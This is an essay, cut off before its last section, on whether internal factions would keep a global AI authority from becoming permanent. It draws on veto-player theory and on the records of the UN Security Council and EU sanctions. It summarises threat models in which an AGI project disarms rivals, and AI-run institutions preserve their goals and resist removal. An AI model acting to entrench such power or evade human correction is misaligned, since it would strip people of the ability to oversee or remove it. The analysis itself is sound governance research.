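# Would internal factions stop a global AI authority from becoming permanent?

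## What the argument claims and how to test it

A global AI authority is a hypothetical international body with binding power over the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence. The case for one is that no single state can make every developer in the world follow safety rules. Some writers fear that a body strong enough to do so could also make its own power permanent. One reply is that an international body would be too divided for that, because national blocs, departments and the followers of ambitious officials would pull it in different directions, and no single purpose would win for good. This sounds plausible given how the United Nations works. Whether it holds depends on the design of the body and on what its factions can block.

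### Two forms of authority

One form of global AI authority is a regulator that would set safety rules, inspect AI developers and order them to stop work that breaks the rules, without owning a leading AI system itself. It is usually compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA reports breaches but leaves states and the UN Security Council to act on them, so a regulator with binding orders would need stronger powers than the IAEA has.

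The other form is a multilateral project, in which several governments jointly build and own the most capable AI in the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how such a project might become a government without anyone founding one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well as a human. Whoever builds it has to decide who has the final say when its written instructions give no clear answer, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project could get so far ahead that it could disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building a rival system. After that, the project would give power back only if it chose to. Forethought calls the scenario speculative and the note a work in progress, and says the outcome depends on how fast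 AI progress is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is.

A regulator depends on states to carry out its orders, so a faction of its members can weaken it by doing nothing. A project of the kind Forethought describes might come to have its own means of force.

### The position in late 2026

Governments were not close to creating either form. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal with 20 other political leaders. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports more than 30 endorsements by the end of October and describes the appeal as a call for "the creation of an international AI agency". In the original text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*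 (2026), the leaders ask UN member states only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The institution would convene states rather than give them orders, and it would become a global AI authority only if governments later added binding powers. The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

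After a summit in September, the United States and China settled for a narrower arrangement. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They used different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Neither the dialogue nor the channel has power over any developer.

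Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

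A handful of governments could start a multilateral project without a worldwide treaty, so permanence is worth worrying about even though the US government would refuse to join a global regulator. Those governments would face the question of how to stop the project from becoming permanent while they were still drafting its rules.

### The fear that the reply answers

The most detailed source for the fear of a permanent AI authority is *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

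Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first argue that AI could preserve an institution's goals. People have always lost something when handing their aims down from generation to generation. AI could store a detailed set of goals, or a whole mind able to judge new cases, in so many error-corrected copies that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could wipe them out. Second, an institution today must delegate to people whose wishes differ from its own, but with AGI it could automate every task on which its survival depends. The AI systems might still drift from their original goals as they learned, so the researchers suggest several remedies, such as resetting the systems often to a tested state, or putting hard cases to many slightly different copies and taking the majority view. Finally, they argue that an institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could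 watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rival from arising, using few of its resources.

Two qualifications matter more than the timescale of millions of years. First, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such a long-lasting institution is feasible, and only briefly discuss how likely it is. They allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution with a goal that its own founders could not later change. Second, they assume that AGI exists. They suspect that researchers could find an adequate way to make AGI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, given enough time and effort, but they leave open whether anyone will.

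The other qualification is that the claim applies only if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the power to defend itself. Nothing in the diplomacy of 2026 comes close to this. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought even a formal agreement between the US and China "may be near impossible", as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But the lack of agreement is only limited reassurance, because in the detailed argument dominance keeps the institution safe from outsiders, and agreement is only one way to get dominance. The runaway project that Forethought describes would be another.

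Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" for any case where an important feature of the long-run future was open before some moment and largely settled after it. Human extinction counts, and so might the lasting survival of liberal democracy. The danger that concerns a designer of international bodies is narrower. It is entrenchment, which happens when nobody, inside or outside an authority, can any longer remove or overrule those who hold its power. The authority's policies might still change every year at the whim of the people in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow for this case, in which an institution may be open to change by certain people's decisions but closed to every other influence.

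### Madison's wager and the three kinds of faction

The best-known version of the argument that division protects people from domination is James Madison's *Federalist* No. 10, a 1787 newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest that is opposed to the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community.

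Madison thought nobody could remove the causes of faction without destroying liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he tried to control its effects. A minority faction might "clog the administration", but it would lose the vote. He worried more about majorities, and relied on the size of the republic to restrain them. A large republic takes in so many parties and interests that a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest, and would find it harder to act together if it did.

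Some of Madison's argument applies poorly to an international body. He could count on elections to defeat a minority that wanted to rule, but the staff and leaders of a global AI authority might never face an election. He was also writing about a country of millions of people, while an AI project might have five or ten member governments. That makes it more like the small republics he distrusted, where a few parties can easily combine into a majority. His argument also concerned how to keep a majority from forming, so it is less useful for working out how to dislodge one that already holds power.

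His definition also assumes that factions are hostile to the common good, which fits poorly here because a group that blocks a power grab may benefit everyone. A better definition is neutral and treats a faction as a group inside a body that pursues its own aim and can help or hinder the body's decisions. A global AI authority could contain three kinds of faction.

A national bloc is a group of member states that vote or bargain together, as the developing countries of the Group of 77 do at the United Nations. It obstructs by voting no, withholding money or threatening to leave.

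A bureaucratic division is a department, regional office or professional group within the staff. The World Health Organization, for example, has six regional offices. The member states of each region choose the candidate for regional director, which gives the directors some independence from headquarters. Officials can obstruct by delaying, withholding information or carrying out orders badly.

A personal faction gathers around one leader, who rewards loyalty with posts or favours. Sepp Blatter was president of FIFA, the governing body of world football, from 1998 to 2015. His critics attribute his long tenure partly to the development money FIFA paid to national associations, each of which had one vote in presidential elections.

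Real cases mix these kinds. In the US government's dispute over selling AI chips to China, Bessent had spoken openly about differences between his department and the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. When asked about the differences in November, he played them down and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to a report carried by AsiaOne. Two departments can quarrel over policy for years and still answer to one person, and the quarrel may strengthen the person who settles it.

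### The reply as an argument

With these terms the reply comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. An authority becomes entrenched only if one stable will directs it. Those who run it must agree, year after year, on keeping its power and on what to do with it.
2. The authority contains factions that are able to obstruct its decisions.
3. Those factions will stay able to obstruct.
4. So no stable will forms, and the authority does not become entrenched.

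Forethought uses a short version of this argument when it prefers a multilateral project to a national one because, if one member government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought claims only that this lowers the risk of autocracy, which is a much weaker claim than that factions would prevent entrenchment.

Much of the reply's appeal comes from the loose word "division", which covers three different outcomes.

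The factions may block one another, so that the body makes no decision. The default rule then determines whether its powers continue or lapse. For example, the United States refused to let other members fill vacant seats on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. The remaining judges' terms ran out, and from December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear new appeals. If the rules had let judges keep their seats until someone replaced them, the same deadlock would have kept them in office indefinitely.

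The body might also make decisions and later reverse them. Since 1984 every Republican president of the United States has applied a rule that keeps certain aid from foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, and every Democratic president has lifted it. The power to set the policy has stayed in the same office throughout. Elections keep that power from becoming entrenched by changing who holds the office. Reversals inside a global AI authority would therefore support the reply only if the people on the losing side could lose their posts.

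The body could also split. From 1378, two and later three rival popes claimed to head the Catholic Church, each with his own cardinals and allied rulers. A church council ended the schism, and after 1417 nearly everyone again recognised a single pope. If an AI project split, some members might leave with a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. That would check any single ruler of the world, but it could also start a race or a war between the two halves, and each half might entrench itself over its own territory.

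### Where the premises can fail

The first premise is false wherever power continues by default. The people in office then need to agree only on leaving things as they are, while their opponents must agree on a change. So anyone judging a design should start with the voting rules. These show who the veto players are, meaning the people or groups who must consent before the existing rule can change. They also show whether each power continues or lapses by default, and whether it has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the members renew it. When there are many veto players, disagreement among them ends a power that has a sunset clause but preserves one that has no end date.

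The second premise can fail because a faction has grievances but no means of obstructing the authority. A regional office that cannot delay anything is not much of an obstacle, however much its officials dislike headquarters. The test is who hires, pays and promotes the secretariat (the permanent staff under the chief official), and whom these staff answer to in practice.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from this premise because factions that are able to obstruct the authority may not want to. Groups that fight over budgets and posts may all depend on the authority for their income and standing, and they may unite to defend it as soon as someone proposes to abolish it. A designer who counts factions without asking what each would lose if the authority ended will overrate the protection they give.

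The third premise is about time, and leaders are the usual threat to it. A leader can buy off some rivals and dismiss others until the winning coalition (the supporters he needs to stay in power) is small and easy to satisfy. The test is whether a leader can appoint and dismiss the people who might unseat him, and whether he can extend his term.

An arrangement's hazard is the chance that it breaks down in a given year, having lasted until then. At a constant hazard of 1 percent, an arrangement has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century (0.99 to the power of 100) and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its average hazard would have to be below about 0.7 in a million. An entrenched authority would therefore need a lower hazard than any human institution has had so far, which gives some support to the reply that factions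 would stop it from becoming permanent. But the balance between factions is also hard to maintain, because the rivals of a would-be permanent ruler have to keep their strength every year, while the ruler has to win only once. If the chance that one faction defeats the others for good is 1 percent a year, the balance also has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

AI administration, in which AI systems do the work of an authority's staff, including enforcement, could weaken the reply by changing both of these hazards. Without officials who might leak a plan or refuse an order, it would be easier for one faction to eliminate the rest and harder for anyone to dislodge it afterwards. The check is therefore whose instructions the AI systems follow, and whether changing those instructions requires the consent of more than one faction.

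## Count the vetoes and see what happens when nobody agrees

Political scientists often work out what a divided body can still decide by counting its veto players, a method George Tsebelis developed in the 1990s. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) contrasts Greece, where only parliament has to approve a new law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president all must, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the president.

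Only an alternative that every veto player prefers to the existing rule can replace it. An extra veto player may reject some of these alternatives but cannot add any, so the set of possible changes shrinks or stays the same.

### Three blocs and one rule

Suppose a global AI authority has three national blocs that want safety rules with strictness 2, 5 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. Each bloc has a veto and prefers whichever rule is closer to the one it wants. No rule between 2 and 8 can change, because the bloc at 2 would veto anything stricter and the bloc at 8 would veto anything laxer. If the existing rule is 9, the blocs would all accept a change to anything between 7 and 9, but the bloc at 8 would veto anything below 7.

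The middle bloc's veto makes no difference in this example, because at least one outer bloc already objects to any change the middle bloc would block. Tsebelis says that the outer players "absorb" such a veto. But adding a fourth bloc at 10 would freeze every rule from 2 to 10, including the one at 9. So the distance between the most extreme veto players matters more than their number. Twelve like-minded governments might change a project's rules more easily than two hostile ones.

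The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the rule is 9 and the bloc at 8 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 8. If the bloc at 2 made the offer instead, it would propose just above 7, the laxest rule the bloc at 8 would accept.

Now suppose that any two of the three blocs can change the rule. If the rule is at 7, the blocs at 2 and 5 both prefer anything between 3 and 7, so together they can move it anywhere in that range. With three vetoes, it would have stayed at 7. But majority voting makes the rule easier to change only if different majorities can form. If the blocs at 5 and 8 have a firm alliance and never vote with the bloc at 2, the rule stays at 7, because any change needs both allies' agreement and they want to move it in opposite directions. Tsebelis therefore counts each partner in a stable majority as a veto player, even if the constitution gives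 it no veto.

Many bodies require something between a simple majority and unanimity. In a 2025 book chapter, *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis places seven legislators at points 1 to 7 on a line. Nobody can alter a rule between 3 and 5 if a change needs five votes, or between 2 and 6 if it needs six. He then moves five of the legislators to the right, three of them past point 7. Under the six-vote requirement, rules between 2 and 6 still cannot change, because the two legislators who did not move are enough to block it. An authority could likewise keep a power long after most of its members had turned against it.

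The chapter also implies that requiring one more party's consent to amend a charter never makes its rules easier to change, and that adding an alternative procedure never makes them harder to change. A founder who wants members to be able to take a power back should therefore give them another way to repeal it, such as a vote in a wider assembly, and avoid adding consent requirements to the existing procedure.

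### Do the written rules decide?

Scholars disagree about how much formal amendment rules matter. Tsebelis (2025) reports in the *Introduction* to the same book that Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions and found no statistically significant effect from the rules. Ginsburg and Melton put more weight on a country's habits of amendment. Tsebelis uses the constitutions of democratic countries to argue that the rules do affect how often amendments happen.

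European history partly supports both sides. The European Community's founding treaty allowed governments to take some decisions by qualified majority, but an informal agreement, the Luxembourg compromise, made unanimity the norm and so created vetoes that the treaty did not contain. The Single European Act, signed in the mid-1980s, brought qualified majority voting into regular use. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the Community completed its single market within five years.

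Countries also sometimes remove a veto player. Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutions with vetoes, such as upper houses, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish a restrictive veto when the institution holding it does not consistently have the same political make-up as its counterpart. If a bloc often uses its veto to frustrate the others, they have a reason to remove it, so the bloc is protected only to the extent that it can also veto changes to the charter.

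### Why unanimity can preserve a bad policy

Vetoes protect whatever is already in force, so internal division is good at keeping the authority from gaining powers its founders withheld, but bad at ending powers they granted without an end date. Deadlock also tends to leave courts and staff freer to act on their own.

The classic account of this problem is *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. He argued that the European Community neither advanced much nor fell apart because national governments made the central decisions themselves and had to agree unanimously, or nearly so.

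Some economists favoured unanimity because it means nobody has to accept a decision that makes them worse off. Scharpf replied that this is true mainly of the first decision. If governments can't agree to set up a common policy, each remains free to act alone. But once the policy exists and leaving is difficult, it continues unless they all agree to change it, so a single government that prefers it can keep it in place against the wishes of all the others.

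The Common Agricultural Policy was his main European example. France wanted to sell food freely to its neighbours, and West Germany wanted to protect its own farmers' high prices. Their compromise opened the market but kept prices far above world levels, and the Community had to buy what farmers could not sell. The annual cost rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Critics complained of waste for years without getting a reform.

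Some reform came in 1984, when the Community was running short of money and could raise more only if every government agreed. Until then the policy had continued by default, and Britain and West Germany, which paid in more than they received, had needed everyone's consent to cut it back. The shortage meant that the policy's defenders needed British and West German consent to keep paying for it.

Scharpf thought the trap would also last, because governments would rather accept policies they disliked than give up their vetoes. He doubted the Single European Act would change much in practice. The burst of legislation that followed suggests he was too pessimistic about ordinary laws, but changing the treaty itself still required unanimity.

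### What the default is worth in numbers

Suppose an authority has five blocs, and one of its powers lapses each year unless all five renew it. If each bloc independently consents with probability 0.9, all five consent with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Each renewal therefore has about a 41 percent chance of failing, and the power has about a 7 percent chance of getting through five renewals in a row.

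Now suppose that the power has no end date and that repeal needs all five blocs. Suppose also that the power is much less popular, so each bloc has a 30 percent chance of favouring repeal in a given year. The chance that all five agree in a given year is about 0.24 percent (0.3 to the power of 5), and the chance of repeal at some point in fifty years is about 11 percent. If the same power had needed annual renewal by all five blocs, it would have had an 83 percent chance of lapsing each year.

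The table below gives the chance that this unpopular power ends in a given year under different voting rules.

| Votes needed to renew or repeal | Power lapses unless renewed | Power continues unless repealed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 47% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 83% | 0.24% |

Under a simple majority, the default makes no difference if somebody calls the vote and every bloc votes. Three blocs that want the power to end can repeal it or refuse to renew it. As the required majority grows, the power becomes easier to end under a sunset clause and harder to end under an open-ended grant.

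### When blocs influence one another

All these figures are for blocs that decide independently. If the five always vote alike, renewal fails in 10 percent of years instead of 41 percent, and repeal succeeds in 30 percent instead of 0.24 percent.

Even a little agreement makes repeal much more likely. Suppose the blocs vote alike in one year out of ten, perhaps after an accident that alarms them all, and independently in the other nine. Renewal still fails in about 38 percent of years, but the annual chance of repeal rises to about 3 percent, and the chance of repeal within fifty years rises from 11 percent to about 80 percent.

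Rivalry has the opposite effect. If one bloc turns against the authority only when another has come to support it, the five may never favour repeal in the same year, and the chance of repeal falls to zero. They would also refuse to renew in different years, so renewal could fail in up to 50 percent of years.

The 11 percent figure also treats each year as independent, but a bloc may hold the same position for decades. If it gains money or security from a power, it has the same reason to defend that power every year. One such bloc with a veto can prevent repeal for as long as its interest lasts. The main question in judging a particular design is therefore whether any veto player has a lasting stake in the power.

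The European Union's sanctions on Russia combine a sunset clause with many vetoes. The EU freezes the assets of nearly 3,000 people and companies and bans the people from travelling to its territory. All 27 governments have had to agree every six months to keep the list from lapsing, as The Straits Times reported in *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026). In September 2026 they missed the deadline for a normal renewal and agreed only a seven-day extension. It was the first such delay since the full-scale war began in 2022, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU extends Russia sanctions talks over Usmanov delisting dispute*.

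The list survived all of the nine or so renewals between 2022 and mid-2026, a record that does not fit a model of independent votes. If each of the 27 governments had independently had just a 1 percent chance of refusing at each renewal, the list would have had about a 24 percent chance of lapsing each time and only about a 9 percent chance of surviving them all.

For years the most visible objector was Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister. After he left office, supporters of Ukraine expected renewals to become easier, but other governments began to object. Il Foglio's *Brussels remains divided over sanctions against Russia* (2026) concludes that they had been relying on his vetoes to avoid objecting openly. Bulgaria's new prime minister, for example, refused to accept parts of the next set of sanctions, as cash.ch reported in *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate*.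 A bloc that has never used its veto may therefore have held back only because another member was using its own.

### Trading votes

One objection to this arithmetic is that blocs bargain. In logrolling, two blocs support each other's proposals, so both pass even if neither would have passed alone. In a side payment, a bloc consents in return for money, a post or an exemption.

The September dispute ended in such a trade. Slovakia wanted to remove two businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, from the list. France supported removing Usmanov, reportedly as part of a prisoner exchange with Azerbaijan, and Luxembourg wanted Fridman removed because he was suing it for €15 billion, according to Il Foglio. Most other governments objected. On 22 September the ambassadors agreed, subject to formal approval, to remove both men and extend the rest of the list for 36 months, according to *EU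 members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The holdouts' demands included two names, and the other governments used the deal to weaken the sunset clause. Over three years, the list would face one renewal vote instead of six. In the five-bloc example, that change raises a power's chance of surviving every renewal from 4 percent to 59 percent. The short term had itself been a concession to Hungary, which used the repeated deadlines to extract favours, according to Newsbomb's *Σλοβακία* (2026). Governments that tire of granting favours at each renewal have a good reason to make renewals less frequent.

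Bargaining tends to help renewal more than repeal. When a power is up for renewal, most members may want to keep it and need to win over only one or two holdouts. To repeal an open-ended power, its opponents have to compensate every veto player that benefits from it, and they have to offer more when the power is more valuable. The 41 percent chance that renewal fails is therefore probably a large overestimate when members can bargain, but bargaining may do little to raise the 0.24 percent chance of repeal.

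Scharpf describes three situations in which side payments do not work well. In the first, governments cannot put a price on what they would lose, as with sovereignty or deeply held principles. In the second, nobody knows who will lose or how much. In the third, everyone faces losses overall, and bargaining can fail because each government concentrates on avoiding its own share.

A bloc deciding whether to give up its part in the world's leading AI project might face all of these problems. It could hardly put a price on its military security or predict what the system would be worth in ten years. Ending the project might leave every member worse off if a race followed. The bloc would also have to trust the others to pay. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* assumes that agreements are enforceable, but if the authority is the strongest power in the world, no outsider could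 enforce a bargain among the blocs that control it.

### What to look for in a charter

The charter's article on voting is only a starting point for finding out who must consent. A judge should add any bloc that has a veto by custom and the members of any alliance that always votes together, then see how far apart their positions are. How the charter counts absent members can also matter. Tsebelis calculates that if a motion needs a majority of all members and a third stay away, three-quarters of those present must vote for it.

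It also matters which decision requires consent, because a charter may have different rules for granting, using, renewing and repealing a power. The rule for amending the sunset clause is especially important. If a simple majority can change an annual renewal into a permanent grant, a unanimity rule for renewal gives little protection, because the majority can avoid the renewal vote.

Frequent renewals give opponents more chances to end a power, but they also give holdouts more chances to demand concessions. One way to limit this bargaining is to let a simple majority renew the power for a short period but require much broader consent for a long one. Then a single holdout could not end the power at once, and a narrow majority could not extend it for decades at a time.

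Finally, a judge should ask what happens after a vote fails. A lapse that removes safety inspectors from every AI laboratory could be dangerous, so inspection may need to continue by default while the power to seize equipment or use force expires. The expiry must also take effect in practice. If the authority's money runs out or its officials lose access to the computers, members can end the power by doing nothing. But if everything keeps running until somebody switches it off, the authority can keep using the power after the charter has taken it away.

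## Check the voting rules against the record of the Security Council

The UN Security Council can give orders that bind nearly every state, and five of its fifteen members hold vetoes. Over eighty years it has set end dates for some measures and left others open-ended. Its record is therefore a good test of whether real governments behave as the arithmetic of default rules predicts.

### What Article 27 requires

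Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each member of the Council has one vote. A procedural decision, such as adding a subject to the agenda, needs nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes and the consent of the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. In practice the Council counts an abstention as consent, so a permanent member has to vote no to block a decision. Any seven members can also block a decision by withholding their votes.

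The permanent members can also veto a motion to treat a question as procedural. The veto list kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library includes three such vetoes by the Soviet Union between 1946 and 1948. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but only the Council can enforce this rule, and permanent members have rarely followed it.

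The great powers received vetoes so that they would join the UN. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a think tank that monitors the Council, notes that any member of the League of Nations' council could block action, and that the United States never joined the League. The UN's founders kept the veto but gave it only to the great powers. When smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference in 1945, US Senator Tom Connally told them they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy. The governments sponsoring the conference argued that nobody could expect them to act on a serious matter because of a decision they had not agreed to.

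### Eighty years of vetoes

The totals below run to 7 April 2026 and come from a running tally, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026).

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

The Soviet Union cast 114 of the vetoes in the first row. It used 51 of them to keep out new members, mostly while the General Assembly leaned towards the West. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since cast more than any other member, most often to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel.

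Vetoes became rare after the Cold War and then common again. Security Council Report counts ten vetoed drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. From 2015 to 2024 the permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts, more than in the previous 25 years combined.

The Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists 44 vetoed drafts between the start of 2011 and September 2025. Russia vetoed 33 of them and the United States vetoed the other 11. China joined Russia in vetoing 14. If blocking a decision had required two permanent members, 30 of the 44 drafts would have passed on the same votes, although China might then have voted against more drafts instead of abstaining.

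Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. They cast four vetoes in 2025, two by the United States on Gaza and two by Russia on amendments to a draft about Ukraine. China and Russia together vetoed another draft in early 2026.

The Council still passes far more proposals than it blocks. By 30 January 2026 it had adopted 2,815 resolutions, or between ten and eleven for every proposal that a veto stopped, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026). In 2024, when vetoes were at their recent peak, it adopted 46. Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) gives that as the lowest number since 1991, and it is well below the 61 that the same organization's *Security Council Statistics* gives for 2017. But the United Nations' *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2024* reports that about two-thirds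 of the 2024 resolutions passed unanimously.

The number of vetoes is a poor measure of deadlock, because members often drop a draft that they expect to fail. In 2025 vetoes fell to their lowest level since 2021, but the Council also adopted fewer decisions than the year before, according to the United Nations. Some members spent months that year seeking a resolution or formal statement on the civil war in Myanmar. China and Russia cast no veto, but their resistance was largely why those members got only a press statement, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

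### The search for a Secretary-General in 2026

The Council also has to agree on a candidate for Secretary-General, who leads the UN's staff. The candidate needs at least nine votes and no veto, and then the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states vote, makes the appointment. António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026.

The Council tests support for secretary-general candidates in secret straw polls, whose results usually leak. In the first poll, on 30 July, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica won ten votes in favour, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Under a nine-vote rule without a veto, the Council could have recommended her that day.

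The permanent members' positions became visible only on 16 October, when they first used red ballots. None of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members, and the three leading candidates each received two "discourage" votes from them, as ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported. New candidates then entered the race, and the Council held two polls without red ballots.

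The Council used red ballots again in its ninth poll, on 20 November. Three permanent members opposed Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, one of the new candidates. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, only one opposed her, but she received eight votes in favour, one too few. Grynspan received eleven in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. These figures are from the Associated Press, published in Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. According to Infokava, every candidate faced opposition from at least one permanent member. By 4 December the Council had not chosen anyone.

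The Charter has no rule for a vacancy. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that without consensus the Council would have to consider "some type of caretaker or interim options", according to Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026). Diplomats have speculated that an under-secretary-general could fill in. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) reported that Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, expected routine work to continue but said the UN could not make senior appointments or settle its budget without a leader.

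Deadlock over a successor removes an incumbent only if his term ends. In November 1996 the United States blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other fourteen Council members supported him. In 1950 the Soviet Union likewise blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, but a majority in the General Assembly kept him in office by extending his term by three years without the Council's recommendation.

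Many organisations let a leader stay until a successor arrives. If the UN Charter had such a rule, a permanent member that liked the Secretary-General could keep him in office by vetoing every rival. inSüdthüringen's *Hängepartie um Guterres-Nachfolge* reports that Guterres has repeatedly said he does not want an extension, but the head of a global AI authority might want one. The authority's charter could instead name a caretaker in advance, limit that person to routine work and bar them from the permanent post.

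### Measures that expire and measures that continue

The cases below differ in what happened when the Council could not agree.

| Measure | Default rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on North Korea sanctions | Lapses | Ended in April 2024 |
| Cross-border aid to Syria | Lapses | Authority ended in July 2023 |
| Sanctions on Mali | Lapse | Ended in August 2023 |
| Sanctions on North Korea | Continue | Outlasted the expert panel |
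| Sanctions on Iraq | Continue | Lasted from 1990 to 2003 |
| UN mission in Kosovo | Continues | Began in 1999 and still active in 2025 |

In each of the votes that ended the first three, thirteen members supported renewal, China abstained and Russia alone voted no.

North Korea gives the clearest comparison because both default rules applied to the same dispute. The Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, after a North Korean nuclear test, and set no end date. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to report on violations, and it had to renew the panel's mandate every year. China and Russia vetoed tougher sanctions in 2022, and Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024. Russia had also pressed for the Council to review the sanctions annually, but it could not use its veto to force this. The same split among the permanent members therefore stopped new sanctions, kept the old ones in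 place and ended the panel.

Russia used several renewals to shrink the UN's authority to deliver aid in Syria before ending it. From 2014 the Council let UN agencies bring aid through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. After a Russian and Chinese veto in December 2019, the Council renewed the arrangement for only two crossings, and after further vetoes in July 2020, for only one. In 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal and obtained a six-month one. The authority lapsed in July 2023, when the Council could not agree on another renewal. The Syrian government later gave the UN permission to use the remaining crossing, so aid continued.

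Russia was also able to end the sanctions on Mali by itself, because the Council had to renew them each year. Lower stakes partly explain the difference from North Korea, since the Mali list covered only a few people, but Russia could never have ended the North Korean sanctions alone because they had no end date.

Most renewals still succeed. In 2025 the Council extended eight of its eleven peacekeeping operations, according to the United Nations. One of the eight, the force in Lebanon, received only a final extension to the end of 2026, after the United States pressed for its closure. The need for renewal gave a reluctant member leverage, but it did not lead to the closure of every mission that a permanent member disliked.

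The three operations that the Council did not extend had no end date. They are the truce observers who arrived in the Middle East in 1948, the observers who arrived in Kashmir in 1949, and the mission in Kosovo. The Council set up the Kosovo mission for an initial twelve months, after which it would continue unless the Council decided otherwise. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and the United States has called for the mission to close, but Russia does not recognise Kosovo and could veto a decision to end it.

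### Iraq and the reverse veto

The sanctions on Iraq had much more serious effects. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council banned nearly all trade with the country. Under the 1991 ceasefire terms, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the disarmament requirements. The United States or Britain could therefore keep the sanctions in place by refusing to agree. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China all wanted to ease them. The Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but it lifted the general embargo only in May 2003, after a US-led invasion had overthrown Saddam Hussein.

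David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this problem the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article, *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*. A reverse veto is the use of the veto to stop the Council from ending a measure it has already begun. Caron proposed that the resolution creating a measure also set a different voting rule for ending it.

The timing matters because opponents of a measure have the most bargaining power before it is adopted. At that point its supporters need them to vote for it, or at least abstain, and may agree in return to make it easy to end. Russia could not get annual reviews of the North Korea sanctions in 2024, but in 2006 it could have made its consent depend on an end date.

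Opponents of the Iraq sanctions could also weaken them through smuggling, which brought goods and money into Iraq through neighbouring countries long before the embargo ended. The sanctions remained legally in force, but their effect depended on governments and traders who had their own reasons to evade them.

### How the Iran deal reversed the default

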